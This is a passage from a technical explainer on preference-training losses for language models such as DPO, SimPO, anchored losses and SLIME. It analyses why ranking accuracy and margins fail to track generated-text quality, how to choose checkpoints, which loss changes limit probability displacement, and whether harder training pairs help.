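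| Raw margin, in nats | −0.2 | 11.5 |
| SLiC-HF hinge without its SFT term | 1.22 | 0 |
| Reference-adjusted hinge, β = 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| DPO loss, β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.27 |

The starting model ranked the pair wrongly, and the trained model ranks it correctly by a wide margin. Both hinge losses have reached zero, so they provide no gradient that would raise the probability of "Paris" again. If every question in the dataset had the same probabilities, ranking accuracy would have risen from 0 to 100%.

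A much better model could have the same margin and losses. If it gave "Paris" 99%, "Lyon" about 0.001% and the empty answer 1%, "Paris" would again be 100,000 times as likely as "Lyon".

These losses can't distinguish the bad model from the good one, although preference training isn't meant to produce the bad one. A pair with the empty answer as the rejected response would reveal the problem, because its raw margin is −6.9. Preference datasets seldom contain such pairs, since the models that write the responses rarely give empty answers.

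### Seventeen runs where better ranking went with worse text

Li and colleagues compared ranking accuracy with text quality in 17 runs that all started from Llama-2-7B and trained on UltraFeedback. Each trained model wrote one answer to each of 300 held-out prompts. Two public reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2 and ArmoRM, then compared these answers with the starting model's. The rank correlation between accuracy and win rate was −0.78 with Skywork and −0.79 with ArmoRM, so the runs that ranked pairs better tended to produce worse text. These are five of the 17 runs:

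| Run | Ranking accuracy | Win rate, Skywork | Win rate, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63% | 68% | 67% |
| Per-token ranking with an SFT term | 63% | 64% | 64% |
| Per-token ranking | 68% | 25% | 6% |
| SimPO | 67% | 7% | 3% |
| SimPO, all weights trained, three times as long | 76% | 7% | 4% |

Most of the correlation comes from a difference between two groups. The three DPO runs and the three runs with an SFT term ranked 63–66% of pairs correctly and won 52–68% of comparisons under Skywork. The other eleven runs, which used per-token scores without an SFT term, ranked 67–76% of pairs correctly but won only 6–26% of comparisons. Within these eleven, the published figures give a rank correlation between accuracy and win rate of only about −0.3 under Skywork and −0.2 under ArmoRM, which is too weak to mean much with so few runs.

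The choice of loss probably explains both numbers, because the larger stopping margins of the per-token losses improve the ranking but allow more damage to the text. Li and colleagues also seem to have measured accuracy with per-token log-probabilities in every run. The per-token losses train that score directly and DPO doesn't, so the comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage.

A negative correlation across these runs doesn't mean that better ranking causes worse text. DPO improved both the ranking and the text of its starting model, which ranked 60% of pairs correctly. The shorter of the two SimPO runs from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B also improved both, raising accuracy from 62% to 67%. The other run trained three times as long and reached 75%, but its text was worse than the starting model's. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate are positively correlated while a model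 is close to its reference model.

### Good at classifying pairs, worse at writing

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) followed their comparison of loss functions with a more controlled test. They trained 770-million-parameter T5 models on four public preference datasets, using the IPO loss throughout. Offline training used pairs from a fixed dataset. In online training, the policy kept generating new pairs, and a separate preference model labelled them. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model to produce the original labels and evaluate the final text.

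The offline policies learned to classify the dataset's pairs, with accuracy rising from chance to between 60 and 70%, while the online policies' accuracy stayed slightly below 50%. Yet at the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policies generally wrote better text, and their best results beat the offline policies' best on all four datasets. Even among the offline runs, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation.

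Online policies never train on the fixed pairs used to measure accuracy, so their low accuracy is not very surprising. They train on their own samples, which change as soon as the policy gets better at separating them.

Tang and colleagues also tested how well each policy ranked pairs of its own samples. Neither the online nor the offline policies did significantly better than chance. An optimal policy would, because it gives better responses a higher probability relative to the reference model. So a policy can classify 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly and still have almost no ability to rank its own responses.

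These accuracy figures come from pairs in the training data, so they show how well the policies fitted those pairs, not how well the policies would do on a validation set. The models were also small, although the gap between online and offline training remained with policies of up to 11 billion parameters.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch between validation metrics and text quality in several models trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The win rate against the starting model rose in the first few epochs and then fell significantly. The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss wasn't the best one.

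Validation loss can also rise while performance on real tasks improves. In *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026), validation loss was lowest near step 600 in three fine-tuning runs and then rose. One run did best on real tasks at step 600, but the other two did best at the end of training (step 1,396). The experiment tested only four checkpoints per run, so the true peaks may be at untested steps.

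### What to measure instead

*MixDPO* (2026) reports the preference margin alongside win rates, partly because the margin doesn't depend on sampling or on a judge. This makes the margin easy to reproduce, but a model can have a high margin and still generate bad text, as the "Paris" model does with its margin of 11.5. We also need to evaluate samples, and in more than one way.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
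|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen response | Probability leaving both responses | Where the probability went, and whether the new text is bad |
| Samples read by a person | Almost any common fault | Rare faults and small differences in quality |
| Length of the samples | Empty, cut-off and runaway answers | Bad text of normal length |
| Repetition counts | Loops | Unrelated words, and loops that vary a word's form |
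| Starting model's log-likelihood of the samples | Strings of unrelated words | Loops, because repeated text is easy to predict |
| Judge's win rate | Overall quality | Rare failures, and faults that the judge likes |

The log-probability of the chosen response needs the least extra computation of these, since the training code already calculates it. Jiaqiang Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, found it useful when training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model for customer service tasks. Tang compared 16 DPO settings and published details of three. The chosen reward in this table is positive if the chosen responses became more likely during training and negative if less likely.

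| Steps | Ranking accuracy | Logged margin | Chosen reward | Result on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 2.83 | +0.03 | Best of the 16 |
| 150 | 91% | 3.93 | −0.28 | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 150, higher learning rate | 94% | 5.05 | −1.16 | Severe forgetting on airline and retail tasks |

The run with the highest accuracy and margin was the worst of the three. The dataset had only 161 pairs, so the differences in accuracy could easily be noise. The chosen reward did separate the good run from the bad ones, but this is one model on one benchmark, and +0.03 is hardly different from zero.

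A negative chosen reward doesn't prove that training has failed. In the experiments by Tang, Guo and colleagues, chosen responses from the dataset became less likely even in the online runs, which produced the best text. In one run of the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the chosen responses also became less likely, but the model's behaviour improved. A large fall in the chosen reward is still a good reason to examine samples before training further.

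Reading 30 samples takes a few minutes. If a fault affects 10% of answers, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 will have it. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 26%, so it is still useful to count faults automatically in several hundred samples.

Average length can hide bad answers. If half the answers are empty and half run to a 512-token limit, the average is an ordinary 256 tokens, so we should count the empty answers and those that reach the limit separately. Reward models may also miss runaway answers. Li and colleagues cut off every sample at 256 tokens, so an answer that would have ended at 300 looked the same as one that would never have ended.

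Repetition counts alone can miss degenerate text. In the Gemma-2-9B run that collapsed onto forms of the word "crash", the standard count flagged no samples as degenerate, although 11 of the 12 saved samples had the problem. The count also depends on how we sample. When Li and colleagues always took the most likely next token, even Llama-2 without further training repeated itself on 27% of prompts. To be useful, a trained model's count therefore needs to be compared with its starting model's count under the same sampling settings.

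The starting model's log-likelihood can detect text that makes no sense but doesn't repeat. The average negative log-likelihood was about 1.5 nats per token for the base Llama-2's own text and between 3.1 and 4.3 for samples from SimPO models trained from base models. Repetitive text can also have a low negative log-likelihood, so this measure works best together with repetition counts. A moderate rise in negative log-likelihood isn't necessarily bad, because a model that has learned a new style will also write text that is less likely under the starting model.

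Judges can assess qualities that none of these counts cover, but each judge has its own biases. In one of the 17 runs, a per-token run that trained all the weights, the model won 24% of comparisons under Skywork and 45% under ArmoRM. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) averages the win rates from two judges and corrects them for length. The correction reduces the advantage of long answers but doesn't remove a judge's other biases. Using a judge that didn't label the training pairs also helps, since the model may have learned the biases of the judge that did.

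Win rates also hide rare failures. If 3% of a model's answers become empty, its win rate falls by at most three percentage points. With 300 prompts, the standard error is about 2.9 points, so the drop could be mistaken for noise. A direct count would find about nine empty answers.

### Choosing a checkpoint

The validation loss is still useful for finding mistakes in the training setup, but it shouldn't be used to choose which checkpoint to keep. If ranking accuracy stays near 50% by ρ, for example, the learning rate may be too low or the labels may be scrambled.

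The size of the margin doesn't reliably show when the text goes bad either. In one long run with OLMo-3, a single token began to take over at a margin of 13 to 27 nats per token, while in OLMo-2 this happened at 44 to 59. Li and colleagues therefore advise against using a fixed margin as a stopping rule.

We can save checkpoints often and use each to answer the same few hundred prompts, with the sampling settings that users will get. In the collapsing runs, a repeating token took over within 100 to 300 steps, so the whole change could happen between checkpoints saved 500 steps apart. We can discard any checkpoint that gives clearly more empty, cut-off or repetitive answers than the starting model, or where the negative log-likelihood of the answers under the starting model jumps sharply.

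A length-corrected win rate is a reasonable way to choose among the remaining checkpoints. If two checkpoints' win rates are within the margin of error, the earlier one is usually safer because it has moved less from the starting model. Someone should also read a sample of the chosen checkpoint's answers before anyone uses it.

The winning checkpoint needs a final test on new prompts. If ten checkpoints are equally good and each win rate has an independent standard error of 2.9 points, the highest win rate will be about 4.5 points too high on average. Testing all the checkpoints on the same prompts makes their errors more alike, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) raises similar concerns about selection bias in supervised fine-tuning, where validation loss can also diverge from the quality of generated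 text.

Sampling new preference pairs from each checkpoint makes the margin depend on what the model writes, but we would still need to read the answers to judge their quality. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) used the largest reward margin to choose a checkpoint during on-policy DPO. Later in that run, the chosen and rejected responses became almost indistinguishable, and ranking accuracy on new pairs collapsed. The same drop could occur whether the answers had all become equally good or equally bad.

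## Which changes to the loss protect generation?

Testing generated samples can catch a damaged checkpoint but doesn't prevent the damage. Ordinary preference losses allow it because they depend only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Most proposed remedies add a term or a weight that makes the loss depend on the chosen or the rejected response individually. Others rescale the gradients or constrain the model's hidden states.

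### Why one weight can't suit every pair

On a single pair, many of these losses move the parameters in the direction

a · g_c − b · g_r

where g_c and g_r are again the gradients of the chosen and the rejected response's log-probability. In DPO the weights a and b are equal. To first order, the chosen response becomes more likely only if a/b exceeds g_c · g_r / ‖g_c‖².

In the earlier example, g_c = (2, 1) and g_r = (4, 1). With weights a = b = 1, the chosen response's log-probability changes by −4 and the rejected one's by −8, so the margin grows by 4. The chosen response's log-probability rises when a/b is above 1.8, but the rejected one's also rises when a/b is above about 1.89. At a/b = 1.85, with b = 1, the changes are +0.25 and −0.35, so the margin grows by only 0.6.

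Protecting the chosen response therefore removes most of the margin on a pair like this. If the two gradients were perpendicular, raising a would help both the chosen response and the margin. The best ratio differs from pair to pair, but most remedies use one setting for the whole dataset.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

An SFT term, −λ · log π(chosen), adds λ to a and leaves b unchanged. SLiC-HF included one from the start, and Pang and colleagues added one to DPO for reasoning tasks in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024). Under DPO, the ratio becomes

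a/b = 1 + λ / (β · σ(−βρ))

The same SFT weight λ can have a strong or weak effect, depending on whether the code divides the SFT term by response length. At β = 0.1, the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to the chosen response's log-probability starts at a magnitude of 0.05. An SFT term with λ = 1 on the total log-probability has a gradient 20 times as large. Dividing that term by a length of 182 tokens reduces its gradient to about a tenth of DPO's starting value.

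Suppose the two gradients in the example stay fixed and no other pair interferes. With the divided term, the chosen response becomes less likely until ρ reaches 26 nats, when DPO's push has weakened enough for the SFT term to outweigh it. The margin stops growing at 28 nats. With λ = 0.045 on the total log-probability, the chosen response becomes more likely from the first step, but the margin stops growing at 2 nats.

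An SFT term also raises the chosen response's probability regardless of its quality. If the model already writes better answers than those in the dataset, the term trains it to imitate worse ones.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in *Smaug* (2024), limits this imitation. It penalises the chosen response only when its probability is below the reference model's:

loss = −log σ(β[ρ − λ · max(0, log ref(chosen) − log π(chosen))])

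Above that level the loss is identical to DPO. Below it, a/b is 1 + λ. The chosen response can still lose probability if the rejected one loses far more. With λ = 5, a chosen response that has lost 10 nats incurs a penalty of 50 nats, so the rejected response must lose more than 60 nats to offset both the penalty and the original loss.

The anchored losses that D'Oosterlinck and colleagues introduced in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) come in two main forms. Writing r for β · log(π / ref) of a single response, they are:

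APO-zero: loss = σ(r of rejected) − σ(r of chosen)

APO-down: loss = σ(r of chosen) − σ(r of chosen − r of rejected)

APO-zero uses separate terms to raise the chosen response's probability and lower the rejected one's. Each push is proportional to σ(r) · (1 − σ(r)), which is largest at r = 0 and shrinks as the response's probability moves away from its reference value in either direction. At the first step the two weights are equal, as in DPO. If the chosen response has lost 10 nats and the rejected one 30 at β = 0.1, the ratio of the chosen weight to the rejected weight, a/b, is about 4.3, which is enough to raise the chosen response in the example. But if the chosen response has lost 50 nats, its push is below 3% of the starting value, so the loss does little to restore a chosen response whose probability has already fallen that far.

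APO-down lowers the chosen response's probability while widening the margin. It suits a model that already writes better answers than the dataset's chosen ones, so developers have to judge the quality of the data before picking a form of APO. DPO-Positive and the anchored losses need a reference model, whereas an SFT term doesn't.

### Pushing less on the rejected response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave a alone and reduce b. They multiply the rejected response's part of the DPO margin by a number f between 0 and 1:

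loss = −log σ(β · log[π(chosen) / ref(chosen)] − f · β · log[π(rejected) / ref(rejected)])

This makes a/b equal to 1/f. In the example, the chosen response rises only if f is below 0.56. At f = 0.95 it still falls, by 3.55 instead of 4.

They prove that, compared with a DPO step, one step with this loss changes the two quantities by amounts proportional to

chosen log-probability: (1 − f) · g_c · g_r

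margin: (1 − f) · (g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²)

For a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the first expression was positive for 71% of UltraFeedback's test pairs and the second was negative for 82%. So for most pairs, a smaller f means a more likely chosen response and a smaller margin.

The factor f also makes the loss depend on changes in log-probability that are common to both responses. If both responses lose 60 nats, the margin in the standard DPO loss doesn't change. With f = 0.95, the margin shrinks by 3 nats and the loss rises, but with f = 1.05, the margin grows by 3 nats, so training can lower the loss by making both responses less likely. This probably explains why a Llama 3 8B run with f = 1.05 soon produced unreadable text.

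Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B on UltraFeedback, with plain DPO as the only baseline. At f = 0.95, perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 for DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean token probability, so these tokens were on average about four times as likely as under DPO. This is strong evidence of less displacement, but perplexity was measured on supplied responses, not generated ones.

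The evidence on generated text is weaker. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge, DPO scored 6.51 with Llama and 6.88 with Qwen. Of 16 settings of f, some fixed and some changing during training, seven beat DPO with Llama and three with Qwen. The best scores were 6.74 with Llama and 7.04 with Qwen, while f = 0.5 scored 6.12 and 6.15. With 16 settings tried per model, leads of about 0.2 could be due to chance.

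In a separate test, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model usually picked DPO-Shift's answers when f was close to 1. But its instructions were to pick the response closer in meaning to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a method that keeps the chosen response likely.

### Rescaling gradients and masking tokens

Normalising the gradients finds a suitable ratio for each pair automatically. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues outline this as one of two potential designs. Dividing each gradient by its own length gives the direction

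g_c / ‖g_c‖ − g_r / ‖g_r‖

If θ is the angle between the gradients and C the step size, the two log-probabilities then change by about

chosen: C · ‖g_c‖ · (1 − cos θ)

rejected: −C · ‖g_r‖ · (1 − cos θ)

The chosen response's log-probability never falls, and the rejected response's never rises. In the example, a/b becomes 1.84, which is within the narrow range that raises the first and lowers the second. A step as long as DPO's would change them by about +0.5 and −0.9, so the margin would grow by 1.4 instead of 4.

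The guarantee covers only the first-order effect of a pair's own update under gradient descent. Updates on other pairs can still lower the probability of the chosen response, and Adam changes the direction of the step. Normalisation also requires two separate gradients for every pair, whereas ordinary training needs only the batch's average gradient.

The second design, sparse preference optimisation, uses a mask that gives each token a weight in the loss, with a sparsity penalty that favours leaving most tokens out. In simplified settings, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues show that the gradients of two whole responses can be closely aligned even when the gradients of individual tokens point in partly opposite directions. In the earlier sentiment example, a good mask would keep "Positive" and "Negative" and drop the five shared words after them, so the loss would no longer push those words down.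 The model would also have to learn the mask, and a bad mask could remove the words that make one answer better.

### Holding the pair's total steady

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, anchor the two responses together. Their method, N-DPO, divides DPO's log-probabilities by response length and adds the penalty

λ · (log[(p_c + p_r) / (q_c + q_r)])²

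Here p_c and p_r are the geometric averages of the policy's token probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, and q_c and q_r are the same averages for the reference model.

In the invented pair from the first section, the reference averages are 0.235 and 0.165, totaling 0.40. The policy's averages are 0.273 and 0.183, totaling 0.46. Both responses have become more likely, so the penalty pushes both down, whereas an SFT term would keep raising the chosen one. If the rejected average fell to nearly zero, the chosen average would have to reach 0.40 to restore the total. The penalty therefore allows the chosen response to gain roughly what the rejected one loses.

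Im and colleagues argue that holding the total steady keeps probability from shifting to responses outside the dataset. But the total is a sum of average token probabilities, not whole-response probabilities, so keeping it constant doesn't fix how much probability remains for other text. The penalty is better understood as a weak constraint on changes in that total. If both responses lose one nat per token, the penalty equals λ, and the largest λ they tried was 0.1.

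The experiments compared N-DPO with several baselines on three models, each trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch. Each cell shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the average change, in points, on seven knowledge and reasoning tests.

| Method | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-7B-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
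| DPO | 23.7%, −2.8 | 21.7%, −3.3 | 9.0%, −1.6 |
| DPO with SFT term | 20.1%, +3.9 | 4.1%, +0.5 | 2.7%, −4.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 18.2%, +0.8 | 15.9%, +1.4 | 4.4%, +1.3 |
| N-DPO | 25.5%, −1.0 | 25.0%, +3.0 | 9.9%, +0.7 |
| SimPO | 26.3%, −3.3 | 26.7%, +1.1 | 5.2%, −0.7 |
| SimPO with the same penalty | 26.1%, −3.4 | 25.5%, +3.7 | 8.7%, −4.8 |

N-DPO beats DPO on both measures for all three models. Llama's relative gain is 15%, although the paper claims more than 20%. With the penalty added to SimPO, Llama improves on the other tests but loses about a point of win rate, OLMo gains in win rate but does much worse on the other tests, and Mistral hardly changes.

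A further comparison suggests that the penalty contributes little. Adding it to length-normalised DPO raised the scores on the three models from 20.2%, 28.5% and 7.3% to 22.1%, 29.4% and 8.0%. These N-DPO scores differ from those in the main comparison by up to 4.4 points, while the penalty added at most 1.9.

Length normalisation doesn't reliably help DPO either. In *SimPO*'s tests, it raised the length-controlled win rate of a Mistral base model from 15.1% to 21.0% but lowered an instruction-tuned Mistral's from 26.8% to 21.7%. *SimPO* attributes the gain to a strong length bias in the base model's preference data.

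The SFT baseline fell from 18.8% to 4.1% on Llama, but the run looks unreliable. The baseline's score on the older AlpacaEval 1 is 76% in one table and 94% in another, and it ranked only 38% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly. Imitating UltraFeedback's responses could still explain a drop, since Llama-3.1-Instruct may write better answers than many of the models that supplied them.

N-DPO's effect on displacement also differed between models. On Llama, DPO lowered the log-probability of the most affected token in a typical response by about 10 nats, while most tokens moved by less than 2.5. N-DPO made these large drops smaller. On Mistral, the average drop among the 5% of tokens that fell most was larger with N-DPO (6.0 nats) than with DPO (4.1). The N-DPO run used three times the learning rate, which may explain the difference.

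The penalty made margins slightly smaller. Raising λ from 0.025 to 0.1 reduced N-DPO's reward margins by 8 to 11%.

### SLIME's combination of terms

Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, combine an SFT term, a floor under the rejected response and a margin loss that eventually goes flat:

loss = −λ_w · log π(chosen) + λ_r · average of softplus(−log π(token) − δ)^p + max(0, m_h − m) · σ(−κ(m − m_s))

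The average is over the rejected response's tokens, and softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)). The second term is small for likely tokens and grows steeply for unlikely ones. In the third term, m is the margin, and the hinge goes flat at the hard margin m_h = 1.5. The sigmoid multiplies the hinge and weakens the push around the soft margin m_s = 1. The loss does not require a reference model.

With the published settings and a per-token margin of zero, the margin loss outweighs the floor until a rejected token's probability falls to about 1.6%. Below that, the floor is stronger and the net effect is to raise the probability. The floor therefore directly counters the tendency of preference losses to keep lowering the probability of text that is already very unlikely.

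The paper defines the margin using total log-probabilities in the main text but per-token log-probabilities in the appendix. A target of 1.5 nats in total would be close to SLiC-HF's, while 1.5 nats per token would make the average chosen token 4.5 times as probable as the average rejected one.

Afanasyev and Iov fine-tuned three small models on a third of UltraFeedback and used the rest for preference training. Each cell shows the MT-Bench score followed by the Arena-Hard win rate.

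| Model | SFT | DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 4.56, 7.5% | 4.92, 11.1% | 4.22, 7.6% | 5.49, 9.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.40, 32.1% | 5.30, 39.0% | 5.72, 25.8% | 5.93, 39.8% |
| Gemma3-4B | 4.71, 7.6% | 5.15, 11.8% | 5.03, 0.7% | 6.15, 13.1% |

SLIME has the highest MT-Bench score on every model, but its Arena-Hard results are within the margin of error of DPO's. DPO and SimPO each ran with a single setting, and SimPO's collapse to 0.7% on Gemma suggests that its setting was poor. Afanasyev and Iov blame the collapse on lost likelihood but report no likelihoods or repetition counts to confirm this.

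In an ablation on Gemma that removed one component at a time, dropping the SFT term lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, almost to DPO's score. Removing any other component left it between 5.74 and 5.90. Changing only the exponent p moved the score between 5.66 and 6.15 with no clear pattern, so the smaller drops from removing the other components may be noise.

SLIME's main cost is tuning. Afanasyev and Iov count seven additional settings, and they tested no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

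### Controlling the hidden states

The remedy that Li and colleagues propose starts with centring, their name for hiding the shared offset from the loss, as in the second of their four tests. Centring leaves most of the offset in the model, so they add one or both of these penalties, where v is the offset:

norm penalty: λ_n · ‖v‖

loudness penalty: λ_l · κ · log Σ exp((change in a token's score from v) / κ)

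The gradient of the norm penalty shrinks the whole offset at a constant rate. The loudness penalty sums over the vocabulary to give a smooth version of the largest score increase, so its gradient falls mostly on the tokens whose scores the offset raises most. On Llama-2, the offset grew from its usual length of 70–85 to 116 under the loudness penalty, but it raised no token's score by more than 4. Adding the norm penalty cut the length to 6–8.

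On the driving data, the full recipe also includes an SFT term with weight 1. Li and colleagues compared this recipe with three simpler remedies, training Llama-2-7B with three times the base training budget. All four runs used the per-token ranking loss on lists of four responses.

| Added to the ranking loss | Lost probability that went to one token | Degenerate samples | Pairs ranked correctly |
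|---|---|---|---|
| SFT term | 71% | 2% | 97% |
| N-DPO | 78% | 18% | 96% |
| DPO-Positive | 81% | 24% | 96% |
| SFT term, centring and loudness penalty | 20% | 6–12% | 95% |

In each of the first three runs, most of the lost probability went to one rare token. With the full recipe, no such peak formed, and the largest share went to an ordinary token. The ranking loss has a much higher stopping margin than DPO, so it is a severe test for N-DPO and DPO-Positive, which were designed for DPO.

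The SFT term alone did best when judged by the generated text, with only 2% of samples degenerate. Generated text and lost probability can give different results because Li and colleagues measured lost probability on rejected responses, which the model may rarely write. They also found that when an SFT term prevents immediate collapse, the peak can move to positions after the desired answer, where the term has no influence.

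The SFT term did most of the work on UltraFeedback too. These win rates compare each trained model's answers with the starting model's, with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge:

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Per-token ranking | 25% |
| With centring | 20% |
| With centring and loudness penalty | 17% |
| With SFT term, weight 1 | 64% |
| With the full recipe, SFT weight 0.1 | 52% |
| With the full recipe, SFT weight 1 | 65% |
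| Plain DPO | 68% |

The difference between 64% and 65% is well within the margin of error. For an ordinary run, plain DPO or an SFT term seems to give the same protection more simply. Computing the offset requires also running each batch through the original model. With adapters (small trainable additions to frozen weights), the code can switch them off for that pass, but training all the weights requires a second copy of the model in memory.

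The recipe also keeps margins smaller. On the driving data, margins reached 30 to 37 nats per token with offset control and 67 to 87 without it. Almost all the difference came from pushing the rejected responses down less, so the chosen responses lost little.

Offset control may be more useful in very long runs with a high stopping margin. At six times the base budget, with an SFT term alone, more than 80% of the probability OLMo-3 lost went to one token. That share was no higher than 45% in any version with offset control. Adding a penalty on the changes that vary by position removed the remaining concentration on one token in OLMo-3. In OLMo-2, the same penalty moved probability to groups of related words, and the samples cycled through the forms of those words.

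## Do harder training pairs help?

Developers can change the training pairs as well as the loss. One common idea is to use harder pairs, because a model soon learns to tell a good answer from nonsense. Some experiments support this, but in others models improved when researchers removed the hard pairs. The results conflict partly because researchers use "hard" in three different senses.

### Three ways a pair can be hard

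A training pair can be hard in three ways. The two responses may be close in quality, so raters would split almost evenly between them. The current model may rank them wrongly. Or the responses may share most of their tokens.

| Why the pair is hard | Push | Label noise | Gradient overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close in quality | Normal at first, but similar pairs with opposite labels partly cancel | High, because the label is nearly a coin flip | Varies, since two equally good answers may share no wording |
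| Ranked wrongly | Full under the raw hinge, and above its starting value under DPO if ρ is negative | Above average | Varies |
| Close in wording | Not affected directly | Low if the difference decides which answer is correct, high if it is trivial | High, so the margin grows slowly |

Suppose the chosen response to "How many legs does a spider have?" is "A spider has eight legs". The rejected response "Spiders have 8 legs" would be close to it in quality, so the label would be arbitrary. "A spider has six legs" would be close in wording, but the label would be certain because the answer is wrong.

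Suppose the model gives "eight" a probability of 30% after "A spider has", gives "six" 60%, and gives the last word the same probability in both sentences. The model then ranks the second pair wrongly, with a raw margin of −0.7 nats. The SLiC-HF hinge loss reaches zero when "eight" is 2.7 times as likely as "six", for example at 66% and 24%. The reference-adjusted hinge loss with β = 0.1 reaches zero only after the margin has grown by 10 nats, when "eight" is about 11,000 times as likely.

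Pairs where the model disagrees with the label are more likely than others to be mislabelled. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the model identifies the better response 80% of the time, whether or not the label is right. The model then disagrees with the label on 26% of pairs: 18% where the model is wrong and 8% where the label is wrong. About 31% of those pairs are therefore mislabelled. If the model is right 90% of the time, the share rises to 50%.

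Different measures of difficulty also pick out different pairs. In *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), margins from a reward model correlated only weakly with margins from a small DPO-trained model, measured relative to its reference model. The DPO margins correlated strongly between models of 1 and 3 billion parameters.

### The case for harder pairs

With a hinge loss, easy pairs soon reach the target margin, after which their loss is zero and the model stops learning from them. Using plausible wrong answers, often called hard negatives, as the rejected responses makes the loss nonzero again.

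Hard negatives can also remove shortcuts. If the rejected responses are all nonsense or all short, the model can lower the loss by learning only to avoid nonsense or to write longer responses. If both responses have the same length and style, the margin has to come from their content.

Real datasets contain such shortcuts. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the three easiest pairs for a Mistral model in the Argilla-7k dataset. In all three, the rejected response is written in a gushing, childish voice with stage directions such as "giggle". A model could rank all three pairs correctly just by scoring that voice lower.

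The most direct support for hard pairs comes from *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (Qi, Xu and Jin, 2025). They computed ρ for every pair with an already preference-tuned model, then trained other models on the 10% of pairs with the lowest values. They report that this selection beat five other ways of choosing the same amount of data across four datasets, and that it beat training on the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases.

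Their explanation is weaker than their results. They point out that pairs with a small ρ have larger gradients under DPO, but this applies to the model that selected the pairs. The model they then train gives all pairs the same weight at first. They also assume that ρ isn't negative, but the ranking uses signed values, so any pairs the selecting model got wrong come first.

### A hinge that is meant to find hard pairs

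A loss can also try to concentrate on hard pairs without any change to the data. Yao, Yuan and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints*, replaced the sigmoids of APO-zero with hinges and called the result APO-hinge-zero:

loss = max(0, 1 − β · log[π(chosen) / ref(chosen)]) + max(0, 1 + β · log[π(rejected) / ref(rejected)])

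At β = 0.1, the loss stops pushing up the chosen response's log-probability once it is 10 nats above the reference model's, and stops pushing down the rejected response's once it is 10 nats below. The two cut-offs apply separately, regardless of the margin between the responses.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with several losses and compared its answers with those of an older OpenAI model, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

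| Training | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| Reference-adjusted hinge | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| APO-zero | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |
| Margin-sigmoid | 31.1% | 13.9% |

APO-hinge-zero beat APO-zero by 2.0 points in win rate and 1.4 in length-controlled win rate. Each score has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so both gains could be noise.

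Yao and colleagues attribute the gains to the hinge's focus on pairs that have not yet reached its cut-off. They suggest that pairs in which the longer answer wins reach the cut-off early, so later training can't rely on length. However, they report that at β = 0.1 the log-ratios rarely reached the cut-off, even late in training. Before the cut-off, a hinge gives equal weight to every pair, so it concentrates on hard pairs less than DPO does. When they raised β to 1 or more, many pairs did reach the cut-off, but within a few iterations too little gradient remained and training stalled.

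The margin-sigmoid loss is another reason to doubt the explanation. It sets DPO's loss to zero on pairs that the model already ranks well enough, which should also concentrate training on hard pairs, but training with it gave the lowest win rate of the eight losses tested. Yao and colleagues suggest that small models still need easy pairs to learn the basics.

### When hard pairs made models worse

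Gao and colleagues measured a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss under models that hadn't been trained on it. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and computed its loss on the other, then repeated this with two more random splits. The loss exceeds log 2 when ρ is negative, which means that training on other pairs moved the model towards the rejected response. A hard pair in this sense conflicts with the rest of the data.

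Four models, each trained on ten different subsets, learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, and ranking the pairs by held-out loss gave nearly the same order.

They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters with DPO on either UltraFeedback or Argilla-7k. When they presented the pairs from easy to hard, an order known as a curriculum, quality fell once training reached the hardest pairs. Training on only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order worked about as well as the curriculum did up to that point, so leaving out hard pairs mattered more than the order.

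Selective DPO trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2 it reached a length-controlled win rate of 27.1% with Mistral-7B and 24.9% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO on all the pairs. Those DPO scores come from the *SimPO* paper, so differences in tuning may explain part of the gap.

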